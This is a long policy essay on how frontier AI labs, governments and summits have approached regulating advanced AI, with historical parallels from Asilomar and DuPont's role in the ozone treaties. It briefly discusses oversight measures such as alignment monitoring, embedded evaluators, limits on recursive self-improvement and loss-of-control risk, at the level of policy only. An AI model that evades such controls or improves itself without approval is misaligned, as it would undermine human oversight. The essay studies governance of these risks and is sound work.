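The method has serious weaknesses. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, call it "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Officials settled both cases in informal talks, so other developers cannot tell what would trigger a restriction or end one. A president could also favour a friendly company. This is a real concern in Anthropic's case, because the same administration had tried to blacklist it four months earlier. PYMNTS reports that the restriction on Anthropic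 increased fears in Europe and Canada of an American "kill switch", which gives those governments a reason to build or buy AI that Washington cannot control.

### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of controls. By December 3 the signatories had set dates for the controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

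| Layer | What each company promised | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Monitor capabilities and alignment, and keep models from breaking into other systems | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form it by December 31 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by December 31 |
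| Board committee | Oversee the other three layers | "Aim to" meet by January 31 |

Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord created no new legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it did not name a common auditor or testing method. A company that breaks its promise would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but the text provides no penalty. The four layers also omit protecting model weights from theft, the commitment on which companies had scored worst in 2025.

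*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raised the enforcement problem twelve days before the signing. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf argued that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An auditor hired under the accord has no such backing.

The accord's one advantage over Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier promises is that Meta and xAI signed it too. Amodei has welcomed it for advocating industry-wide steps similar to the one Anthropic took alone. It came only 17 days after his September essay, so the labs' public agreement that month probably helped. But Mark Zuckerberg, who had reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, also praised the accord, and a document that both he and Amodei could support was unlikely to constrain either of them much.

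The accord says that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group could press companies to meet their deadlines, but it cannot fine a company for breaking a voluntary promise.

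### What Amodei has asked Congress for

Until 2026 Anthropic mainly asked legislators for transparency. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that the risks had become clear enough to justify binding rules. Under the proposal Anthropic published with it, a qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

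The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of those areas, subject to safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to secure their weights and report serious incidents promptly.

Anthropic's lobbying in October was much less demanding. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, a leaked draft bill that it had privately shared with lawmakers would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Those include an Illinois law that will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. The draft also let companies pay their own evaluators, and its conditions for blocking a model were so strict that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it.

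On November 30 Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details.

1. Risk assessment. A company would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security when it starts training a new frontier model and when it starts using one internally, as well as at release. It would also have to report serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
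3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Pacing. An agency would set capability thresholds and could block the training or deployment of models that passed them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he gave no values for the thresholds.

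The main advance since June is that principles 1, 2 and 4 would cover models a lab has not released. Many of the EU AI Act's duties may not apply to these models.

In response to a complaint about the October draft, Amodei also wrote that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. He wants compliance to be mandatory because a single company that refused could endanger the public.

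Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI called the essay very good but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for what it says. In a post reproduced by Common Dreams (2026), he wrote that the October draft, the only federal bill the company has supported, did not attempt what the essay describes. As a test, he proposed that someone write the strong bill and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. Amodei has promised to make passing the five principles one of his top priorities as chief executive, so Congress may be able to run that test in 2027.

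### The OpenAI alternative

Altman and Brockman's essay, published on the same day as Amodei's, puts much less weight on government. They want labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They say the criteria for passing the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

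| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | A public agency, under a law | Labs, through shared standards |
| What triggers them | Capability thresholds with no stated values | Thresholds based on perplexity and other tests |
| Who enforces them | Regulators with power to block models | Nobody named |
| Wait before using a model to build the next | 60 to 90 days at first | None proposed |

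Perplexity, the measure OpenAI favours, shows how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If those probabilities rise to one half, its perplexity falls to 2, so lower is better. Perplexity is attractive for setting a threshold during training because it changes smoothly as models improve and a lab can calculate it before training the model to act as an assistant.

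Perplexity is harder to use across labs because each lab divides text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and gives each a probability of one eighth, while another splits it into 200 tokens and gives each a probability of about 0.354, the square root of one eighth. Both give the whole passage the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 8 and the second about 2.8. Labs could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, though they would also have to agree on the text and make sure nobody had trained on it.

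According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed the measure on November 22, acknowledged that it is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures on internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The company has agreed to publish them despite their commercial sensitivity. Amodei called the metric a step towards a common measure of capability.

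The two plans could work together, with labs developing the measure and an agency enforcing a limit based on it. On its own, OpenAI's plan would be a voluntary agreement among competitors, which would be hard to enforce and could violate antitrust law.

### What Congress has done

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation without setting federal safety rules in return. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected, so Amodei deserves little of the credit.

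Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a federal testing programme before release. The bill resembles what Amodei asked for nine months later. If Bullock is right about Anthropic's lobbying, the company chose to write its own draft rather than support this existing bipartisan bill.

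A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, as Morris notes. That makes regulation more likely, but most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto what passes. So a lab that wants a law needs Republican votes, which makes Sacks's opposition important.

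### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture since at least October 2025. In August 2026 he called the idea of a government-overseen standards body a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him predicting that models would wait in line for tests while China won. According to Ya Libnan, he renewed the charge after Amodei's November essay, writing that the fixed costs of its proposals would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

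Fixed costs can favour large companies. Suppose testing and audits cost $30 million a year. That is 0.06% of revenue for a lab with sales of $50 billion and 10% for a start-up with sales of $300 million. If the law applied to both, the start-up would have a serious complaint.

But Amodei's law would apply only to companies whose models are at or near the frontier, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) also reports. Nearly all of Sacks's small custom models would be exempt. If a start-up reached the frontier by spending $1 billion on training, $30 million would add 3% to that bill, a real cost but one unlikely to decide whether the company can compete.

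The other proposals distribute their costs differently.

| Proposal | Who bears most of the cost | Likely effect on competition |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, audits and risk assessments | Frontier developers, with the smallest hit hardest | Somewhat favours large labs |
| Embedded evaluators | Frontier developers, through staff time and the risk of leaks | Somewhat favours large labs |
| A 60- to 90-day wait | The lab with the most useful new model | Helps followers catch up |
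| Capability thresholds | The first labs to reach them | Helps followers until they reach the same threshold |
| Anthropic's October draft | States that lose powers, and the public if evaluators are lenient | Favours all covered labs |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Every frontier lab and its investors | Removes much of the leaders' advantage |

Amodei's speed limit would restrict Anthropic more than most of its rivals whenever it was ahead, so it seems unlikely to be a plan to protect the company's position. It could still favor the leading labs if an agency set a threshold just above what they had already reached, because they could sell their existing models while newcomers had to meet new conditions. A fixed computing threshold would also begin to apply to smaller companies as chips became cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, a $1 billion training run would cost $250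 million after four years.

The charge of regulatory capture fits the October draft much better than the November principles. The draft would have weakened state oversight and let companies pay the people who judged them. Those terms would have benefited Anthropic without necessarily harming start-ups, so Sacks misses the more worrying form of capture by focusing on small companies. He also has his own interests, since venture capitalists profit when young AI companies face fewer rules.

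The labs reply that they want limits on themselves. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had pressed for regulation even when it was accused of hype or regulatory capture. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it backs a competitive ecosystem rather than a race with a single winner. The exemption for small companies is the best part of this answer, but it leaves a gap in safety because advocates of stricter rules also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. A law that covered those models would impose the costs Sacks objects to.

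### The charge that the proposals are too weak

Sanders and Casar object that slowing down is not enough if the industry is heading for a disaster. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also want to stop training new models entirely, according to Ya Libnan.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models one at a time cannot work, because nobody knows how to reliably predict how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. Principles 2 and 5 both depend on judging individual models. An agency could refuse permission until a developer showed that its model was safe, but companies with billions of dollars at stake would put strong pressure on the agency to approve their models.

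Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He would slow development at home and further limit China's access to chips and data centres. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If so, his disagreement with Sanders and Casar is mainly about China. Otherwise, they disagree about whether current methods can make superintelligence safe, which a deal with Beijing would not settle.

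The speed limit is the proposal most directly aimed at recursive self-improvement, and Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that it would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. As with Anthropic's own 14-day wait, the setback depends on how much the new model speeds up research:

setback = length of wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up).

A 90-day wait delays the lab's research by about eight days if the model would make research 10% faster, and by 81 days if it would make research ten times faster. But once the wait ends, a lab using the faster model does ten months of research in a month. The initial wait gives people time to study such a model but doesn't limit what the lab does with it afterwards, so the agency's power to extend the wait would matter more than whether the initial wait is 60 or 90 days.

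## Summits and dialogues that labs attend or convene

An American limit on the speed of AI development would not bind developers in other countries, so lab leaders have also taken their case to international meetings. Unlike an essay or open letter, a meeting lets the parties find out what the others know and would accept, set a deadline for everyone to produce something, and found an institution that keeps working after the meeting ends.

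Finding out what others would accept matters most when each party would hold back if it trusted the rest. In the earlier game between two countries, each does best by matching the other when a catastrophe costs 30. If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability q, its expected payoff from holding back (on the left) beats its payoff from accelerating (on the right) when

60q + 10(1 − q) > 50q + 30(1 − q),

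which means when q is above two-thirds. A meeting that raised q from 50% to 70% would change the country's choice without changing any payoff. If the catastrophe costs only 10, however, accelerating pays more whatever the value of q. Talking then helps only if it changes how dangerous the parties believe the race to be.

### Asilomar, 1975

Scientists often cite a meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California as the model for such meetings. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses.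 They also called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the moratorium a review date.

About 150 people attended in February 1975, most of them molecular biologists. They disagreed at first. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to drop the moratorium. On the third evening, lawyers explained that scientists could be liable for injuries caused by their experiments, which made precautions more attractive. By the end, most supported resuming research with safeguards matched to the risk. The riskier work would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and scientists would forgo a few experiments entirely. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued similar guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them as the risks turned out to be smaller than feared.

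By Berg's account, scientists observed the moratorium everywhere. They had good reasons to, since few laboratories could do the experiments and most of those depended on public grants that the NIH could withdraw. The NIH later withdrew grants from Martin Cline, a Californian doctor who had tried gene therapy on patients without the required approval. The moratorium delayed research by some months, but the scientists lost no sales, because Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was founded only in 1976. The guidelines never bound companies that used their own money, although many said they would follow them.

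The frontier AI labs are also few enough to meet in one room. But their money comes from private investors and customers, so no public funder can cut it off if they ignore a meeting's decisions.

### The four AI summits

Britain held the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and three more have followed.

| Summit | What labs contributed | What lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety policies, and a promise to let governments test models early | Britain's AI Safety Institute and an international expert report |
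| Seoul, May 2024 | A promise by 16 companies to publish safety frameworks | The frameworks, and a network of national safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Frameworks due by that date, and investment | Investment plans and a foundation for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Promises to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages | A joint declaration and business deals |

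At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration recognising that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Several labs agreed to let the new British institute test models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. But in April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only major lab to have given anything like the promised access. The institute, which had a staff and a budget, kept asking, and it tested an Anthropic model before release that June and an OpenAI model by the end of the year.

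Governments at Bletchley also asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a scientific report on AI risks. His group published an interim version for Seoul and has since produced full editions, most recently the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Officials in countries without a frontier lab can use the report, rather than a company's briefing, to learn what frontier models can do.

The governments did less well than the companies at meeting the deadline they set in Seoul. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration there, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers also planned to work with companies and academics to develop proposals on severe risks before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The leaders' statement from Paris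 contained no agreed thresholds for such risks.

By then the hosts had shifted attention away from safety. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris meeting to attract investment, and Vice President JD Vance told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China signed in Paris after declining to sign in Seoul. The United States and Britain did not sign in Paris, and Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. In New Delhi the Indian government focused on access to AI and its economic benefits, and more than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, which was easier to sign because it committed them to very little on safety.

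### Whether the Seoul companies kept their word

The Seoul commitments were unusually specific for a summit document. Each company's framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds, according to AGORA's text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

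An early version of METR's list of published frameworks makes it possible to sort the original 16 signatories.

| Position at about the time of the deadline | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before Seoul | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published one after Seoul | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (a draft) |
| Had published no framework for severe risks | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

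Ten of the 16 companies had published something, including seven of the 13 that had not done so before making the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter standard and found that ten of the 16 had failed to fulfil some part of the promise. It gave six an F, and no company scored higher than Anthropic's B−.

The deadline clearly affected when companies published their policies. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all did so in the week before the Paris summit opened, and Google DeepMind's first framework appeared four days before the Seoul summit. Some of these companies might eventually have written a policy without a summit.

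The deadline did less to improve the frameworks' quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them and calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every point would get 54%, three times the median. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. Google wrote in its updated framework, published days before the Paris summit, that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, an exception the Seoul text does not include.

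Little happened to the companies that missed the deadline. The same six still had no framework for severe risks in METR's later list. The British government added more signatories to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), three days before the deadline. Of the four companies that joined after Seoul, 01.AI and MiniMax have not published frameworks either. Mistral's chief executive was a guest of the G7 leaders in 2026. His company has a more serious obligation under the EU's code of practice, which it signed and which requires a framework for any model with systemic risk.

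Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. It published a six-page card three weeks later. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that sixty British lawmakers had signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that called this a breach of the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that the British institute had tested the model.

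The commitments required companies to report on their models publicly but set no date for doing so, so Google had a defence. When a member of Parliament asked about this, the minister answered that the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She welcomed Google's latest framework and did not mention a penalty.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to stop seems to conflict with the "in the extreme" clause, although the text also lets companies change their approach if they explain why. No summit host is known to have challenged the decision.

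The Seoul summit had less success with Chinese developers. Zhipu was the only one to sign there, although the organisers had approached others, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven months later, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed a parallel set of commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. The companies promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. The resemblance between the two sets of commitments suggests that the summit had some influence, but Chinese regulations already required many models to be assessed before release.

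### Évian and the Security Council

Lab leaders had two chances in 2026 to address many governments at once. One was on June 17, when Altman, Amodei and Hassabis joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch at Évian-les-Bains in France. Ya Libnan's *New global order* (2026), a reposted Axios column, quotes Altman telling them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

The three men wanted different things, so a minister who asked what the industry would accept would have heard several answers. PYMNTS reports that Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies, excluding China, that would cooperate on access to frontier models and trade in chips. Altman wanted a forum to set testing standards, and Hassabis wanted an American-led standards body. According to the opinion site TechRound, Amodei expected AI to surpass people in most fields within one to two years, while Hassabis expected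 it within three to five.

TechRound found that no specific framework emerged from the G7 lunch, and no government decision is known to have resulted from it. Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks* reports that Macron said there that regulation had become imperative, but France was already bound by the AI Act. The restrictions on Anthropic's models ended soon afterwards, but the company was already negotiating over them in Washington. The most visible follow-up was Hassabis's plan for a standards body, which he published in July.

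On September 23 Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, along with Bengio and Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue. Amodei asked for common testing standards, better verification, international reporting of serious incidents and agreements against using AI to make biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator. The United States can veto any Council resolution, so his opposition ruled out a Council-backed regulator for now.

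Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The same article reports that Washington and Beijing had already discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. They announced one two days after the briefing, but the speakers shouldn't be credited with it, because the two governments had agreed in May to start official talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Britain promised at the Council to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, which gives labs another date to work towards, though British officials had probably planned this before the meeting.

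### Unofficial dialogues with China

In what diplomats call Track 2 dialogues, experts who do not represent their governments can discuss ideas that officials cannot yet endorse. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held such talks on AI and national security since 2019, with support from philanthropies. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), describes participants working through simulated crises as well as discussing principles.

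The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The dialogues bring together senior scientists such as Bengio and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

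Some labs have taken part in private talks with Chinese experts. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met them twice in Geneva in 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings, and the American, British and Chinese governments knew about them. Large Chinese technology companies did not attend, so the American labs learned little directly about what their Chinese competitors would accept.

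The best evidence that these dialogues affect governments is based on timing. In September 2024, the scientists' group met in Venice and called on governments to build institutions for AI emergencies. Zhang and colleagues compare this statement with what Chinese authorities did next.

| Date | Action in China |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | A standards committee published a draft guide to emergency response for generative AI |
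| February 2025 | The national emergency plan listed AI security beside earthquakes and epidemics |
| April 2025 | President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI |

Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the statement caused any of this. Three months is a short time to conceive and draft a technical guide, so the committee had probably begun work before the Venice meeting. The guide also deals mainly with ordinary security incidents, while the scientists were worried about catastrophes. But Yao and another signatory, Xue Lan, have advised the Chinese government and could have passed the idea to officials without leaving a public record.

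The link is similar for nuclear weapons. Participants in the Brookings and Tsinghua talks had discussed keeping AI out of nuclear command for years before November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the United States, Britain and France had already adopted that position in 2022. The talks may have served their purpose as an unofficial channel by helping Chinese officials see that Washington was serious, but outsiders can't confirm this.

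American labs have struggled to reach agreements even with each other. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. The two labs had carried out a similar exchange in 2025.

### Whether meetings replace rules

Critics say summits let governments appear active while companies choose the topics. Before Bletchley, more than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups signed an open letter complaining that the event gave too much influence to a few companies and too little to the people AI was already harming. By July 2026, labs were weakening their safety promises although governments had not yet put a durable alternative in place, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

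The summit hosts have not consistently legislated less than other countries, which they should have done if summits replaced legislation. Britain has passed no law on frontier AI, but South Korea passed a general AI law seven months after its summit, and the EU completed its AI Act during the same period. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading labs had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Bengio said in 2024 that the voluntary commitments would need to be backed by regulation. The companies' frameworks gave California legislators a model to copy, even if the commitments did not make any government act.

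The charge about the agenda is partly right. At Bletchley, officials concentrated on the catastrophic risks that lab leaders were warning about. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) describes how Amodei, in Évian, urged democracies not to "splinter" over advanced AI while Canada and the EU were planning to depend less on American models. His advice may have been sound, but it was also good for Anthropic's sales. Altman met privately with several heads of state that day and heard that they wanted AI companies as dependable partners. Experts can also narrow an agenda, as Berg and his fellow organisers did at Asilomar when they kept biological weapons and most ethical questions off the programme.

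However, labs could not keep safety at the top of the agenda once a host wanted something else. Amodei's complaint about Paris did not change the programme in New Delhi. A lab leader who wants more from a summit could ask the host to publish which companies have kept their earlier promises and to invite only those companies. A compliant lab would lose almost nothing under this rule, and Mistral would have had a reason to write a framework before Évian.

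## Earlier treaties that industry helped or hindered

Unlike a summit declaration, which companies can ignore, a treaty can oblige governments to control every company within their borders. American chemical makers helped bring about treaties banning ozone-depleting chemicals and chemical weapons, while drug makers resisted inspections for biological weapons. In 1946, some of the scientists who developed the atomic bomb helped write a plan for controlling it, but governments never agreed to the plan.

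### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In the mid-1970s the American company DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health. Meanwhile it lobbied for a delay of two or three years and warned that industries relying on CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Its chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale", as quoted in *Du Pont*, a case study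 by critics of the company.

Some companies that bought CFCs acted before legislators did. Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, dropped CFCs from its sprays in 1975, and other companies followed. The United States banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978. European governments rejected that approach, so European producers kept their aerosol business. By one estimate, American producers lost 20% of the global market as a result.

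In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits to other uses. DuPont helped organise a lobby of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose this. Scientists then lowered their estimates of eventual ozone loss, the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring. In 1986 DuPont's scientists modelled the effect of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September the company announced that it would support an international limit. It wanted to cap production rather than cut it, and it preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten.

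The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont supported it, but in early 1988 still told senators that deeper cuts were unjustified. That March, a scientific panel that included a DuPont employee reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within about a week, DuPont decided to stop making CFCs altogether, although its chairman gave no date (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*). Governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for most CFCs forward to 1996.

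### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont said it had followed the science, and one of its executives told Congress that nobody discussed money in the week of the 1988 decision. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, similarly argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials influenced both DuPont and the American government. The timing partly supports this explanation, since DuPont changed its position after new findings in both 1986 and 1988. But in 1986 scientists still disagreed about whether CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and for more than a decade DuPont had treated such uncertainty as a reason to wait.

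The threat of American regulation had also become more serious. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to act and won a settlement that required a decision on domestic CFC production by 1986, according to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*. Joe Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division, and the director of the Alliance thought that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont was therefore comparing a treaty with tough American rules rather than with no regulation.

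DuPont had already seen, with the aerosol ban, what happened when a rule applied only to American producers. Maxwell and Briscoe write that its support for the Montreal Protocol depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage from it. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join and threatened to ban imports of products made with CFCs from those countries. This made it hard for a country to stay out and take business from producers in countries that had joined.

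Historians disagree most about the role of substitutes. CFCs had become a poor business, and their real prices had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and to face less competition. A producer that sold only 40% of its former volume at five times the old price would double its revenue, though the new chemicals also cost more to make. Nobody would buy the substitutes while CFCs were legal and cheap, so DuPont needed regulation to create a market for them.

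Dialogue Earth says that DuPont had patented a process for making HFC-134a, the leading alternative, in 1980, and argues that the company's support for regulation depended on having substitutes. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested whether the substitutes were ready. She counted patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 candidate molecules and compared them with those on industrial pollutants unrelated to ozone. Few patents or articles on the substitutes appeared before 1987. Her main estimate is that the protocol then increased the number of patents by 400%, while another method gives an increase of about 135%.

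She also found that patents increased gradually. If companies had been hiding finished inventions until the treaty was certain, they would probably have filed a burst of applications as soon as governments signed it.

The two accounts fit together fairly well. DuPont knew which molecules to work on, but not how to make them cheaply or whether they were safe to use. *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* (Los Angeles Times) reports that in 1988 DuPont still said alternatives for refrigeration and other key uses were at least five years away. It could promise replacements with some confidence, and the treaty gave it a reason to pay for developing them. It could also afford to be wrong, because *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) notes that CFCs brought in only 2% of its revenue in 1987.

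The prospect of strict American regulation best explains why DuPont changed its position in 1986. The low profits, candidate substitutes and unequal rules had all existed by about 1980, when the company was still organising opposition. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole then made strict domestic rules more likely. Substitutes and low profits explain why DuPont responded by supporting a treaty instead of continuing to oppose regulation.

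### How much credit DuPont deserves

Maxwell and Briscoe call DuPont's decision to support international regulation the critical moment in the controversy, though they also think the treaty needed political pressure and scientific evidence. Falkner focuses on the period after 1987. He argues that companies influenced the timetable, because governments relied on them to judge which substitutes were feasible and how soon, but did not dictate the terms.

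There is good evidence that governments were responsible for much of the progress towards the treaty. They reached agreement even though the French producer Atochem opposed it until negotiations ended. President Reagan overruled members of his own administration to approve it. Britain, the main European opponent, gave up the presidency of the European Community at a convenient time, so countries that favoured controls led the European side. None of this depended on DuPont, which would have preferred a slower schedule.

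Opponents of an agreement lost one of their best arguments when the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years. DuPont probably sped up the agreement and helped governments tighten it later, but governments might well have agreed on some limit without the company. David Doniger of the NRDC similarly said in 1988 that "a late conversion is better than no conversion at all" (*Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, Los Angeles Times).

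DuPont then lobbied against an early ban on HCFCs, which it had invested in and which damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do. Under the terms agreed in 1995, industrial countries could use HCFCs until 2020 and use them to service existing equipment for another ten years. But the company did not always favour delay. It had planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, but the American government asked it to continue for another year so that drivers could keep their air conditioning working.

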